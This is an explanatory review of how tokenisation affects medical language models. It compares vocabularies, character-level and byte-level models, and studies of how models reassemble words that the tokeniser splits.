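Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues measured how rarely tokenisers find the meaningful parts of medical words, and expected better splits to produce a better model. A model that receives "nephr" as a token in common words should be able to apply what it learns to rare words with the same part. So they built a tokeniser that splits medical terms much more sensibly and trained a model with it. The model did hardly any better than one with PubMedBERT's tokeniser, and they concluded that pretraining makes a model robust to poor splits.

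### A vocabulary of word parts

The team first needed a program that could divide words that were not in its training data. They fine-tuned CANINE, a language model that processes text one character at a time, on about 459,000 English words with reference divisions. For each character, it predicts whether a new word part begins there. On medical words it reached a segmentation F1 of 74.1, compared with 16.2 for BERT's tokeniser and 19.2 for PubMedBERT's.

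CANINE could not serve as the tokeniser itself. It can cut a word anywhere, so it would keep producing pieces for which the language model had no vector. The researchers used it to make a fixed vocabulary instead:

1. They extracted every single word from the phrases in the Unified Medical Language System and divided the words with CANINE, which gave about 250,000 distinct pieces.
2. They dropped the pieces that occurred only once, leaving 55,580.
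3. They added BERT's general vocabulary, so that the tokeniser would not cut ordinary English words into medical parts.
4. They removed duplicates and had 80,181 tokens.

The new tokeniser, BioVocabBERT, searches for the longest match from the left, as BERT's does. Its segmentation F1 was 48.5, far above the older tokenisers' scores but far below CANINE's. Some of the shortfall probably comes from the longest-match search, which can run past the end of a word part, as it does in "nephropathy".

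### Two models that differ in their tokeniser

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues then pretrained two encoders, one with PubMedBERT's tokeniser and one with BioVocabBERT's. Both learned from the same 4 billion words and had as much training as the original PubMedBERT. The team tested them on the five entity recognition datasets from BLURB, first with all the training examples and then with only 1,000 or 500. A model trained on few examples depends more on what it learned in pretraining, so any benefit from better splits should be easier to detect.

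| Names to find | F1, PubMedBERT's tokeniser | F1, BioVocabBERT | Difference | Difference with 1,000 examples | Difference with 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases (NCBI-Disease) | 87.1 | 86.7 | −0.4 | −0.6 | +0.5 |
| Diseases (BC5CDR) | 84.7 | 85.2 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Chemicals (BC5CDR) | 93.0 | 93.4 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Genes and related terms (JNLPBA) | 78.2 | 78.9 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +0.7 |
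| Genes (BC2GM) | 83.4 | 83.5 | +0.1 | +1.4 | +2.0 |

With all the training data, the average gain is 0.3 points, and many of the differences are no larger than the variation between fine-tuning runs. With 500 examples, the average gain is 0.8 points. The largest gain is on the gene names of BC2GM, where F1 rose from 69.5 to 71.5. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues call the low-data gains small and inconsistent. Still, BioVocabBERT scores higher in nine of the ten comparisons, so better splits may help a little when labelled examples are scarce. The low-data scores come from development sets, which researchers use to choose training settings, so they are less reliable than scores on fresh test data.

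For entity linking, the team gave the models no training examples. The top-ranked entry was correct for 88.5% of the disease names in NCBI-Disease with PubMedBERT's tokeniser and for 87.6% with BioVocabBERT. On MedMentions, a more varied collection, the figures were 44.9% and 45.4%. The two differed by no more than 0.9 points on any of the four datasets.

The originally published PubMedBERT has the same vocabulary as the team's copy, yet it scored only 77.8% on NCBI-Disease. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues suggest that their copy did better because they trained it only to predict hidden words, while the original was also trained to predict whether two sentences belonged together. If so, this change in training raised the score by more than 10 points, compared with a difference of less than 1 point from changing the tokeniser.

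### Epicarditis and its neighbours

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues examined individual words to see how their copy of PubMedBERT handles bad splits. One was epicarditis, an inflammation of the heart's outer layer, which PubMedBERT's tokeniser splits into epic-ardi-tis. They looked for the five most similar words in two ways, first by averaging the vectors of the word pieces as they enter the model, and then by using the model's final output for a special token that stands for the whole input.

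| Nearest by word-piece vectors | Nearest by final output |
|---|---|
| epicardiectomy (epic-ardi-ectomy) | pancarditis (panc-ardi-tis) |
| pancarditis (panc-ardi-tis) | perimyocarditis (peri-my-ocardi-tis) |
| epicardin (epic-ardi-n) | myopericarditis (myo-peri-car-di-tis) |
| epicardium (epic-ardi-um) | myoendocarditis (myo-end-ocardi-tis) |
| endopericarditis (endop-eric-ardi-tis) | pleuropericarditis (pleu-rop-eric-ardi-tis) |

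Every word on the left shares at least two of its three fragments with epicarditis, but the words include names for an operation, a protein and a layer of tissue. All five words on the right name inflammations of the heart or the tissue around it, and three of them share only the fragment "tis" with epicarditis. Between input and output, the model has evidently replaced much of the similarity in spelling with similarity in meaning.

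The same happens with "postinfectional", which the tokeniser splits into postin-fection-al. Its neighbours include "postinjection" and "postinfusion", which also begin with "postin", when words are compared by their word-piece vectors. Those two disappear when words are compared by the model's final output, and "reinfection" and "superinfection" are among the nearest words. Other examples are less clear. The two nearest neighbours of "neurogastrointestinal" are the same by both methods, and both contain the same run of fragments, ga-st-ro-intestinal. They are also related in meaning, so this example can't show whether the match comes from shared fragments or shared meaning. The team's seven published examples illustrate the repair but do not show how often it succeeds.

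### How words are rebuilt in the early layers

Since 2024, researchers have studied this process layer by layer in larger models that write text. They call it detokenisation, a term that *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) attributes to work by Elhage and colleagues in 2022. Unlike BERT, these models process text from left to right, so only the last piece of a word can draw on all the others.

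Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, mainly studied a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They took words that its tokeniser keeps whole, such as "cats", and split them artificially, for example into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they compared the vector of the last piece with the input vectors of all the tokens in the vocabulary, and counted the word as recovered if "cats" was the closest. The model recovered 93.2% of the split words in at least one layer.

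Words that the tokeniser always splits have no input vector of their own, so Kaplan and colleagues used a different test for them. They took the vector at the word's last piece and inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word twice. The model had to write out all the original pieces from that one vector. It succeeded for 64% of words with vectors from layers 5 to 7, and for 77.4% with a vector from at least one layer.

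Besides attention, each layer has a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's vector separately. In layers 1 and 2, the last piece of a split word draws heavily on the pieces before it. Over the next few layers, the feed-forward parts add vectors that resemble the whole word. When Kaplan and colleagues removed those additions, which occurred in about 5% of layers, the recovery rate fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen additions had little effect.

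They also tested the rebuilt vectors on biomedical text by giving Llama 2 new tokens for words that recur in PubMed abstracts. Each new token started with a vector derived from the one the model had built itself. After brief training that adjusted only the new vectors, the model predicted 51.1% of tokens correctly, compared with 51.7% under the original vocabulary. It predicted 47.9% correctly when each new token instead started from the average of its pieces' vectors. Llama 2 had therefore formed usable vectors for many biomedical words that its vocabulary lacks.

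Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, isolated the steps more precisely. They measured success by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Here a is the vector at the last piece of a split word, and b is the same model's vector for the whole word, both taken near the final layer. Only some splits work. Po-or scored 0.91 for "poor", but err-or scored 0.48 for "error", although both end in "or".

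Such pairs allow activation patching, in which researchers copy an internal result from one run of a model into another. Busigin and Pinter copied the output of attention at "or" from the successful run into the failed one. If that output carries the information needed to build "poor", the failed run should move towards "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs, similarity to the successful word averaged 0.43 before the change, and a complete rebuild would have brought it to 0.95. Copying the output of attention in the model's second layer closed 53% of that gap, raising the similarity to about 0.71.

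Busigin and Pinter then used pairs with the same first piece, such as fo-lder and fo-od. For these pairs, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in information about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward part combines it with the last piece. They found both steps in all twelve models they tested, from eight families.

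These results bear on the argument by Gu and colleagues that a model with a general vocabulary wastes capacity on reassembling words. In Llama 2, a word split into two pieces was mostly rebuilt by the third layer, and a word split into six by the seventh. Going from two pieces to three added about three layers, and each further piece added less than one. A large model may therefore use little more capacity to reassemble a heavily split drug name than a moderately split one.

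Rebuilding split words could take up a larger share of the layers in BERT, whose smaller version has only 12. BERT also represents word order with a learned vector for each position, and the text-writing models that do the same needed 5 to 10 layers to rebuild words. Busigin and Pinter did not test encoders such as BERT, so the number of layers it needs is unknown.

Only one of these studies, *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Khwaja, Chen and colleagues, 2026), deals directly with medical meaning. The researchers asked models which of two compounds belonged to a class such as "vasoconstrictor agents", drugs that narrow blood vessels. Llama 3.1 and a biomedical model based on Llama answered 90% and 92% correctly. When the researchers copied internal vectors between questions about different classes, the middle tokens of the class name affected the answer more than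 its last token did. The effect came mainly from the first ten layers. This differs from the pattern Kaplan and colleagues found, but a class name often consists of several words and may not behave like one split word.

Khwaja and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell opposite drug classes apart, such as stimulants and depressants of the central nervous system. The classifiers did poorly with single tokens but almost perfectly with the sum of all the tokens in the name, even before the model's first layer. This is weak evidence about meaning, because each class had one fixed name and a classifier could succeed by detecting which tokens were present.

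### Where rebuilding fails

In the test by Kaplan and colleagues, 22.6% of naturally split words could not be recovered whole from any layer of Llama 2. Some of these may still have been usable, since the test requires the model to spell out the word from a single vector. But another of their experiments suggests that rare words are a weak point. A classifier using the model's internal vectors distinguished real words from scrambled fragments with up to 89% accuracy, but the real words it mistook for nonsense were often rare and complex, as many medical terms are.

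The model also recovered misspelt words less often, matching 66% of them to the correct word in at least one layer, compared with 93.2% of correctly spelt words that the researchers had split.

When a model fails to rebuild a split word, this affects what it predicts next. Busigin and Pinter divided their split words into five groups by similarity to the whole word. In the best group, the model's most likely next token was the same as for the unsplit word 78% of the time, and in the worst group 24%. Kaplan and colleagues found a smaller effect when they asked Llama 2 for the capitals of countries. The model was right 95% of the time when the country's name was whole and 88% when they split it.

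A model can handle a split word only if it has learned to combine the pieces, and pieces that make sense to a person do not always meet that condition. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into ad-vanced, the model predicted almost the same continuations as for the whole word. When they split it along grammatical lines, into advance-d, the model predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". This may help explain why BioVocabBERT's more meaningful pieces brought so little benefit.

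The artificial splits in these experiments are also harder for a model than the ones a tokeniser makes. A model receives "naloxone" as the same four pieces every time, so it can learn that combination, but ca-ts may never have appeared in its training data. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) split all of the input text at random and tested three models on 20 general benchmarks. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and were instruction-tuned, meaning trained to answer requests. Qwen 2.5 kept 93.4% of its original performance on average, Llama 3.1 kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 kept 73.1%. A tokeniser's regular splits of common terms probably cause smaller losses. But the name of a rare disease may appear only a few times in training, so its regular split could be almost as unfamiliar as a random one.

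*The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content* (Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel, 2024) compared the word vectors of BERT-type encoders with a dictionary-based measure of word similarity. The vectors of split words were often worse than those of whole words, but for nouns with several meanings they were better. The researchers also compared words of similar frequency, because split words are usually rarer and rarity alone could make their vectors worse. All the words came from general English, so the results may not carry over to drug names.

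### What the BioVocabBERT comparison leaves open

Neither model in the comparison by Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues had a purely general vocabulary. PubMedBERT's vocabulary already keeps common medical terms whole, so those terms had no bad splits to repair. The experiment tests whether word pieces need to be meaningful, but not whether a model performs worse when its tokeniser splits "naloxone" and thousands of other common terms, which is the harm Gu and colleagues had in mind.

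A small experiment suggests that a general vocabulary can make a text-writing model less accurate on medical questions. *BioMedLM* (2024) compares two versions of a biomedical model with 125 million parameters. The version with GPT-2's general tokeniser, which splits the word "thrombin" (a clotting protein) into th-rom-bin, correctly answered 33.05% of the medical exam questions in the MedQA test. The version with a biomedical tokeniser answered 34.98% correctly. Both scores are low, and a gap of 2 points between them is weak evidence about models that can answer most of the questions.

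The new vocabulary was almost three times as large as PubMedBERT's, with 80,181 tokens against 28,895. At 768 parameters per token, that adds about 39 million parameters to the model, and pretraining took three days instead of two. The extra size could have raised the scores, and then the better splits contributed even less than the results suggest. It could also have lowered the scores and hidden a benefit, because each token occurs less often in training when the vocabulary is larger. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues did not separate the two effects. They also note that their tokeniser fell well short of CANINE's 74.1, so a more accurate one might still help.

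Rare terms are the most likely to need repair, but they make up little of the test data. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues therefore grouped words by frequency, hid 10,000 occurrences from each group, and had both models predict them. The models did about equally well on rare words. BioVocabBERT was better on words that occurred 500 to 5,000 times and worse on the most common ones. But the models had to predict the hidden words from context, so the experiment doesn't show how well either one interprets a rare word that is split into pieces.

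### French: sixteen tokenisers and 23 tasks

In *How Important Is Tokenization in French Medical Masked Language Models?*, Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues (2024) ran a larger experiment that did include general vocabularies. They built tokenisers from four sources of text with two methods, byte-pair encoding and a program called SentencePiece. They made each of these eight with and without a list of about 600 French medical word parts, such as "céphal-" (head) and "-thérapie". All sixteen had 32,000 tokens. They then pretrained one encoder from scratch with each tokeniser, on the same 1.1 billion words of French medical text, and tested every encoder on 23 tasks.

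With the word parts added, the medical byte-pair tokeniser split 34.6% of 150 medical terms exactly as in the reference, up from 21.3%. But they improved results on only about a quarter of the tasks. Average scores on the 13 entity recognition tasks fell in all eight pairs of models, by up to about 2 points. This agrees with the BioVocabBERT result, and here both tokenisers in each pair had vocabularies of the same size.

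Studies of general language disagree about whether splitting words into meaningful parts helps models. Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor (2025), in *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages*, found that the match between tokens and word parts explained at most 2.4% of the variation in models' scores, and that better matches went with slightly lower scores. *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology* (2025) reports a moderate link between better matches and higher scores on tasks such as entity recognition and grammatical analysis in languages with complex word forms, although the choice of tokenising method mattered more than the match.

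The French results also allow a comparison of medical and general vocabularies. The table gives average scores on the 13 entity recognition tasks for the eight tokenisers without added word parts.

| Source of vocabulary | Tokens per word, byte-pair | F1, byte-pair | Tokens per word, SentencePiece | F1, SentencePiece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French medical text | 1.39 | 63.9 | 1.38 | 65.0 |
| French Wikipedia | 1.56 | 64.1 | 1.55 | 64.1 |
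| Multilingual web text | 1.54 | 64.6 | 1.52 | 64.2 |
| English biomedical papers | 2.30 | 62.6 | 2.26 | 61.3 |

Models with the medical vocabulary scored about a point higher than those with the general ones when using SentencePiece, and slightly lower when using byte-pair encoding. A general vocabulary in the right language therefore did not consistently lower scores. Models with English vocabularies scored lowest, but still above 61, even though their tokenisers produced around 65% more tokens per word than the medical ones.

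Labrak and colleagues nevertheless found that fewer tokens per word went with higher scores. The correlation averaged −0.48 across the tasks, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 none. It was strongest in some of the entity recognition tasks, reaching −0.88 in one. This supports the critics of heavy splitting, but much of the range in tokens per word comes from the English vocabularies, which also differ from the others in coming from another language and lacking many French letter sequences. The two French medical tokenisers produce almost the same number of tokens per word, yet their entity recognition scores differ by more than a point, so something other than the number of tokens must also matter.

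*DrBenchmark* (2024), which compares existing French and biomedical models, likewise concludes that tokenisation seems to play a minor role, because models that split words quite differently had similar scores. Those models also differed in their training text, so this is weaker evidence than the results from the sixteen matched models.

### Spanish: more pieces, lower scores

The Spanish evidence seems at first to support the critics. In *Biomedical and Clinical Language Models for Spanish*, Carrino, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2021) tested encoders on drug names, descriptions of tumours, and details in stroke patients' discharge reports from 18 hospitals. They grouped the names by the number of pieces each tokeniser produced and calculated F1 for each group. F1 fell as the number of pieces rose, most clearly from seven upwards, and the team concluded that models should avoid heavy splitting.

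But names split into many pieces are also longer and often rarer, and many consist of several words. Any of these traits can make a name harder to find, even if each of its words is a single token. Isolating the effect of splitting would require comparing the same names under different vocabularies.

Carrino and colleagues trained two models that come close to this. Both learned from the same mixture of biomedical and hospital text, each with a vocabulary of 52,000 tokens. One vocabulary came from the whole mixture and the other only from the hospital documents.

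| Names to find | F1, mixed vocabulary | F1, hospital vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and chemicals | 90.0 | 89.3 |
| Tumour descriptions | 83.3 | 84.4 |
| Details in stroke reports | 88.1 | 88.5 |

The hospital vocabulary split the names into slightly fewer tokens, an average of 6.0 instead of 6.3, and scored higher on two of the three tasks. On drug names, it scored lower than the mixed vocabulary even though it kept more of them whole (25% compared with 18%).

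Other models from the same study suggest that the training method can make up for extra splitting. Carrino and colleagues pretrained encoders on biomedical text alone, using vocabularies of 30,000 or 52,000 tokens. The smaller vocabulary kept only half as many drug names whole. When they hid word pieces individually during pretraining, the model with the smaller vocabulary scored the same as the one with the larger vocabulary on the drug task and up to 1 point lower on the other two tasks. With whole-word masking, which hides all of a word's pieces together, it scored 0.2 to 0.3 points higher on all three. These differences are within or close to the variation between runs, but their direction is what one would expect if whole-word masking teaches a model to treat a word's pieces as a unit.

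## The case for reading characters instead of word pieces

Whole-word masking still relies on a tokeniser that splits words into pieces. *CharacterBERT* (El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues, 2020) is a version of BERT that drops word pieces and builds one vector for each word from its characters.

They began with a vocabulary count that they later repeated in their 2022 study. About 13% of word occurrences in medical text were words, such as "paracetamol", that a medical vocabulary keeps whole but BERT's splits. At that rate, a 20-word sentence contains two or three such words. The count measures how often the vocabularies differ, not whether the difference harms a model.

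A medical vocabulary would keep those words whole, but it is also a fixed list, so it would still split rare terms such as "borborygmi", many new drug names and most misspellings. A model that reads characters needs no list of words or word pieces for its input.

### From letters to a word vector

BERT looks up a stored vector for each token. CharacterBERT computes a vector for each word instead, using a component from ELMo, an earlier language model. For naloxone it works as follows:

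1. The program takes the word as a sequence of characters, up to a maximum of 50.
2. It looks up a vector of 16 numbers for each character, so naloxone becomes eight short vectors.
3. It applies filters, which are small sets of learned weights, to every run of neighbouring characters. A filter of width 3 covers "nal", "alo", "lox", "oxo", "xon" and "one" in turn and computes a score for each. This operation is a convolution. CharacterBERT has 2,048 filters in seven widths, from 32 that cover one character to 1,024 that cover seven.
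4. It keeps only the highest score from each filter, which is known as max-pooling. Every word now has 2,048 numbers, whatever its length.
5. It passes these numbers through two highway layers. Each one computes a transformed version of its input and blends it with the original: output = g × transformed + (1 − g) × original. The layer calculates a separate g, between 0 and 1, for every number.
6. It multiplies the result by a learned matrix, a step called projection, which leaves 768 numbers, the size of BERT's vectors.

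The usual 12 layers then process the sentence, with one vector per word. A filter of width 5 could respond to "nephr" in both "nephropathy" and "nephrectomy", whereas BERT's tokeniser splits those letters up. The model would have to learn such a filter during training, and El Boukkouri and colleagues did not examine what their trained filters respond to. The model is slightly smaller than BERT, with 104.6 million parameters instead of 109.5 million, because it doesn't store a vector for each of 30,000 tokens.

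CharacterBERT also differs from BERT in what it learns to predict. Without word pieces, it has to predict each hidden word whole, from a list of the 100,000 most frequent words in the training text. The training program never hides rarer words, so rare medical terms appear only as context and the model is not trained to predict them.

### The comparison with BERT

El Boukkouri and colleagues trained CharacterBERT and a BERT counterpart under the same conditions, first on general text and then on about a billion words of hospital notes and research abstracts. They fine-tuned each model ten times per task, with a different random seed each time. They also combined the runs into ten ensembles of nine, each leaving out a different run. The ensembles usually decide by majority vote. The table shows median scores for the two medical models.

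| Task | BERT, single run | CharacterBERT, single run | BERT, ensemble | CharacterBERT, ensemble | Ensemble difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals and proteins (ChemProt) | 71.93 | 73.44 | 73.94 | 75.40 | +1.46 |
| Drug interactions (DDI) | 77.93 | 80.38 | 80.20 | 82.74 | +2.54 |
| Clinical inference (MedNLI) | 84.25 | 84.95 | 85.65 | 85.97 | +0.32 |
| Clinical concepts (i2b2) | 89.01 | 89.24 | 89.51 | 89.75 | +0.24 |
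| Clinical sentence similarity (ClinicalSTS) | 84.98 | 84.80 | 86.08 | 85.62 | −0.46 |

The two clear gains are on biomedical text. On the three clinical tasks, the differences are half a point or less, and one is a loss. That loss may mean little, because it is on ClinicalSTS, which has only 318 test pairs and on which CharacterBERT's scores varied widely between runs. The small gain on i2b2 is more informative because i2b2 has a large test set and tests entity recognition in hospital notes, where splitting names into pieces should do the most harm.

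Even the larger gains may come partly from CharacterBERT predicting whole words, which its BERT counterpart did not do, rather than from reading characters. Predicting whole words resembles whole-word masking, which raised scores in the PubMedBERT experiments.

A medical vocabulary may achieve much of the same improvement. In 2022, El Boukkouri and colleagues used the same training settings for a BERT with a medical vocabulary. After two rounds of training on medical text, its mean scores were within 0.7 points of CharacterBERT's single-run medians on all four tasks that the studies share. The comparison is rough because it sets means against medians and the studies' medical texts were not identical.

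The choice of training text mattered more than the switch from word pieces to characters. On clinical inference, further training on medical text raised the BERT ensemble's score from 78.90 to 85.65, a gain of almost 7 points, while switching to characters added 0.3.

### Misspelt words

Reading characters should help most when a word contains a typing error. If someone types "naloxine" for "naloxone", the three-letter runs "nal", "alo" and "lox" are unchanged, so filters of width 3 compute the same scores for them. A word-piece tokeniser may split the misspelt word in different places and give the model different vectors.

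El Boukkouri and colleagues tested the effect of misspellings on MedNLI. They altered each word with a fixed probability by removing, adding or replacing one character, or swapping two adjacent ones. On the original test set, the medical CharacterBERT was less than 1 point ahead of the medical BERT. With 40% of the test words altered, it was about 5 points ahead, although both scores had fallen.

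When the researchers also put similar errors into the training data, both models handled misspellings better, and CharacterBERT remained the better of the two. A team that already has a word-piece model can therefore make it somewhat more robust to misspellings without replacing it. *CharBERT* (2020) reports a similar pattern on general text. BERT's scores dropped by more than 30% on misspelt test sets, and training on misspellings helped moderately. CharBERT, which keeps word pieces but adds information about their characters, had the smallest drop.

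Insensitivity to single letters could also be a disadvantage if it makes a character model confuse drugs with very similar names, such as hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, and hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure. The experiment altered words at random and did not test for this confusion.

### Twice the pretraining time

Pretraining took 55 hours for CharacterBERT and 26.5 hours for BERT on the same 16 graphics processors. The filters account for part of the difference, but BERT trains faster mainly because it uses the same token vectors to represent its input and to predict hidden tokens. CharacterBERT has no such vectors to share, so it needs a separate output for its 100,000 words.

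The slowdown was smaller in the later stages. Fine-tuning was 19% slower on average, and the finished model was about as fast as BERT. On drug interactions it took 29% less time, probably because BERT's tokeniser splits many drug names, which makes its inputs longer.

CharacterBERT has found some clinical use. *Heart disease risk factors detection from electronic health records* has it as one of its methods for representing words, and describes replacing word pieces as very important in specialised fields such as medicine.

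### From characters to bytes

CharacterBERT still divides text into words and can predict only words on its list, which would seriously limit a model that generates text. Later researchers mostly stopped using words as units. *CANINE* (2021) introduced the character model that Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues used to divide medical words. Simply replacing word pieces with characters gave poor results, so CANINE uses convolutions to shorten the sequence before its deep layers. *ByT5* (2021) introduced a model that processes bytes. The paper also notes that neural language models worked directly on characters as early as 2011.

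Sequence length is the main obstacle. A token of Meta's Llama 3 covers 4.4 bytes on average, so a byte model receives a sequence more than four times as long. If every position attends to every other, the byte model has about 19 times as many pairs to compare. *MambaByte* (2024) avoids these comparisons by carrying forward a running summary of the text. With 972 million parameters, it was competitive with word-piece models.

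The *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) groups bytes into patches. A small auxiliary model predicts the text byte by byte, and a new patch starts where the next byte is hard to predict. The large main model then runs once per patch. H-Net, from *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), learns where to put the boundaries as part of its training. In English text, it puts many of them at spaces without being programmed to look for words.

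Both papers compare a byte model with a word-piece model that had the same training text and used about the same amount of computation. One of their tests is HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the best of four continuations for a short passage, so random guessing would score about 25%. The researchers also altered the passages in five ways, including dropping letters, repeating letters and adding random capitals.

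| Model | Input | Original text (%) | Average of five disturbances (%) | Dropped letters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 design, 1 trillion training tokens | word pieces | 79.1 | 56.9 | 53.8 |
| Byte Latent Transformer, same data | bytes | 80.6 | 64.3 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 16 trillion training tokens | word pieces | 80.7 | 64.3 | 57.3 |
| Comparison model for H-Net | word pieces | 58.0 | 32.3 | 30.7 |
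| H-Net, same data | bytes | 62.2 | 40.9 | 34.7 |

With equal training data, the byte models scored 7 to 9 points higher on disturbed text. But Llama 3.1, which uses word pieces, matched the Byte Latent Transformer after training on 16 times as much text. Evidently, a word-piece model can be just as stable on this test if it is trained on enough text. Llama 3.1 still did worse on spelling. On CUTE, a set of tasks such as spelling out a word or swapping its letters, it scored 20.0% and the Byte Latent Transformer scored 54.1%.

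H-Net's gain also depended on the type of disturbance. It was 16 points with random capitals and 19 with text entirely in capitals, but only 4 with dropped letters, the disturbance closest to a typing error.

### What the extra computation buys

A byte model still has to put words back together. It receives "naloxone" as eight bytes, while BERT receives it as four tokens. If reassembly wastes capacity, as Gu and colleagues argued, byte models should waste more than any word-piece model.

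Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, found that byte models predicted text better than word-piece models with the same number of parameters, but worse than word-piece models trained with the same amount of computation. The byte models performed more computation per parameter because their sequences were longer, and they had two training aids that the word-piece models lacked. Passing text through the layers of the word-piece models four times closed most of the gap in prediction, so much of the byte models' advantage seems to come from the additional computation.

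Wang and colleagues also found that byte models form larger units internally. When a model with a billion parameters copied a string of words, its middle layers drew mainly on a few positions near the ends of words, even after the researchers removed the spaces. Without retraining the model, they then made 7 of its 28 layers work on averages that each covered about four bytes, and its task scores barely changed. The same change badly damaged a word-piece model.

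The comparisons of prediction use bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode one byte of text. Lower is better, and many researchers treat the measure as neutral between tokenisers. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, showed that it is not:

bits per byte = tokens per byte × bits per token

An untrained model gives every token in its vocabulary about the same probability. With a vocabulary of the 256 possible bytes, it scores log₂ 256 = 8 bits per byte. With Llama 3's 128,000 tokens, which average 4.4 bytes each, it scores about 17 bits per token, or 3.9 bits per byte. The second score is about half the first, although neither model has learned anything. Among 85 trained models that differed in their tokeniser, Schaeffer and Koyejo found at most a weak link between bits per byte and task scores on four benchmarks. Task accuracy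 is therefore better evidence for or against byte models than bits per byte.

### Byte models on medical questions

Few teams can afford to train a large byte model from scratch, so Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Retrofitting language models to operate over bytes*, converted existing word-piece models. They kept the large central part of each model and added small components that turn bytes into patches and back. The conversion needed less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget. Averaged over a broad set of tasks, the converted models scored within a point of the originals.

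The tasks included two collections of medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA.

| Original model | MedQA, word pieces (%) | MedQA, bytes (%) | MedMCQA, word pieces (%) | MedMCQA, bytes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 62.2 | 59.8 | 63.5 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6 | 45.7 | 56.9 | 49.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 42.0 | 42.4 | 48.2 | 47.8 |

Reading bytes brought no clear benefit on medical questions, and Llama 3 scored 7 to 8 points lower after conversion to bytes. The conversion involved further training on new data, which may have caused some of that loss. Only Olmo 3 had a control for this, a word-piece version with the same further training. That version scored 42.9% and 48.9%, about half a point and one point above the byte version.

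These models are also an incomplete test of the case against fixed word pieces. In the first stage of conversion, Minixhofer and colleagues trained each model to place its patch boundaries where the original tokeniser had split the text, which it soon did with over 99% accuracy. They also kept the original token vectors as additional input. A drug name that the old tokeniser split into fragments probably still reaches the central part of the model in much the same fragments, though the model now has access to the letters as well. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) describes another compromise, which keeps the tokeniser but builds each token's vector from its bytes, so the sequence does not get longer.

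All leading language models still used word pieces in October 2026, according to Minixhofer and colleagues. There seems to be no published test of a byte-level model from 2024 to 2026 on hospital notes. Exam questions are edited text with few misspellings or improvised abbreviations, so they are a poor test of byte models' main strength. For clinical text, the best evidence for characters is still CharacterBERT's 5-point lead on artificially misspelt sentences.

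## What happens when only the vocabulary is changed

Moving from word pieces to characters changes the whole input side of a model. A narrower test changes only the vocabulary, the list of tokens, and keeps the model's design and training text the same. If a general vocabulary makes a medical model worse, replacing it with a medical vocabulary should raise the model's scores.

In practice, changing the vocabulary also changes the length of the input and often the size of the model. Tokens added to an existing model also start without trained vectors. How much an experiment shows about vocabulary depends on how the researchers handled these side effects.

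### Three tokenisers for radiology reports

Warr, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Specialised or Generic?*, trained small text-writing models to summarise radiology reports. Each model received the findings section, where the radiologist describes the scan, and had to write the conclusion. The reports covered chest X-rays, CT scans, and PET-CT scans of cancer patients. For each collection, the team compared three byte-pair tokenisers:

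- GPT-2's general tokeniser, with about 50,000 tokens
- a medical tokeniser built from PubMed abstracts, with 30,000
- a radiology tokeniser built from the collection's own reports, with 9,000 to 11,000

The general tokeniser averaged 2.7 tokens per word. It split even "consolidation", a routine term for lung tissue filled with fluid, into cons-olid-ation. The radiology tokeniser did not split any word that occurred at least three times in the reports.

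All the models had the same eight-layer design and started from random weights, so none of the vocabularies had the advantage of weights already fitted to it. Warr and colleagues trained one set of models only on the reports and another on PubMed abstracts first, then the reports. The table shows two measures, both on a scale of 0 to 100. ROUGE-L measures how much of the reference conclusion's wording appears in the same order in the generated conclusion. Disease F1 compares the diseases that an automatic labeller finds in the two conclusions, and no such labeller exists for PET-CT.

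| Reports | Vocabulary | ROUGE-L, no pretraining | ROUGE-L, pretrained | Disease F1, no pretraining | Disease F1, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | radiology | 34.4 | 35.9 | 60.4 | 62.2 |
| X-ray | medical | 32.5 | 35.5 | 59.4 | 62.1 |
| X-ray | general | 21.4 | 22.0 | 50.4 | 52.7 |
| CT | radiology | 42.3 | 46.8 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| CT | medical | 40.0 | 43.5 | 54.4 | 59.8 |
| CT | general | 39.5 | 45.1 | 47.9 | 62.0 |
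| PET-CT | radiology | 29.8 | 28.0 | – | – |
| PET-CT | medical | 28.3 | 27.7 | – | – |
| PET-CT | general | 23.4 | 26.1 | – | – |

Without pretraining, the radiology vocabulary beat the general one on every measure. Pretraining narrowed the gap on two of the three collections. On CT reports, disease F1 with the general vocabulary rose by 14 points, to slightly above the score with the radiology vocabulary. On PET-CT reports, the ROUGE-L gap shrank from 6.4 points to 1.9, partly because the radiology model's score fell. Warr and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model how the fragments of medical words belong together, as defenders of general vocabularies would expect.

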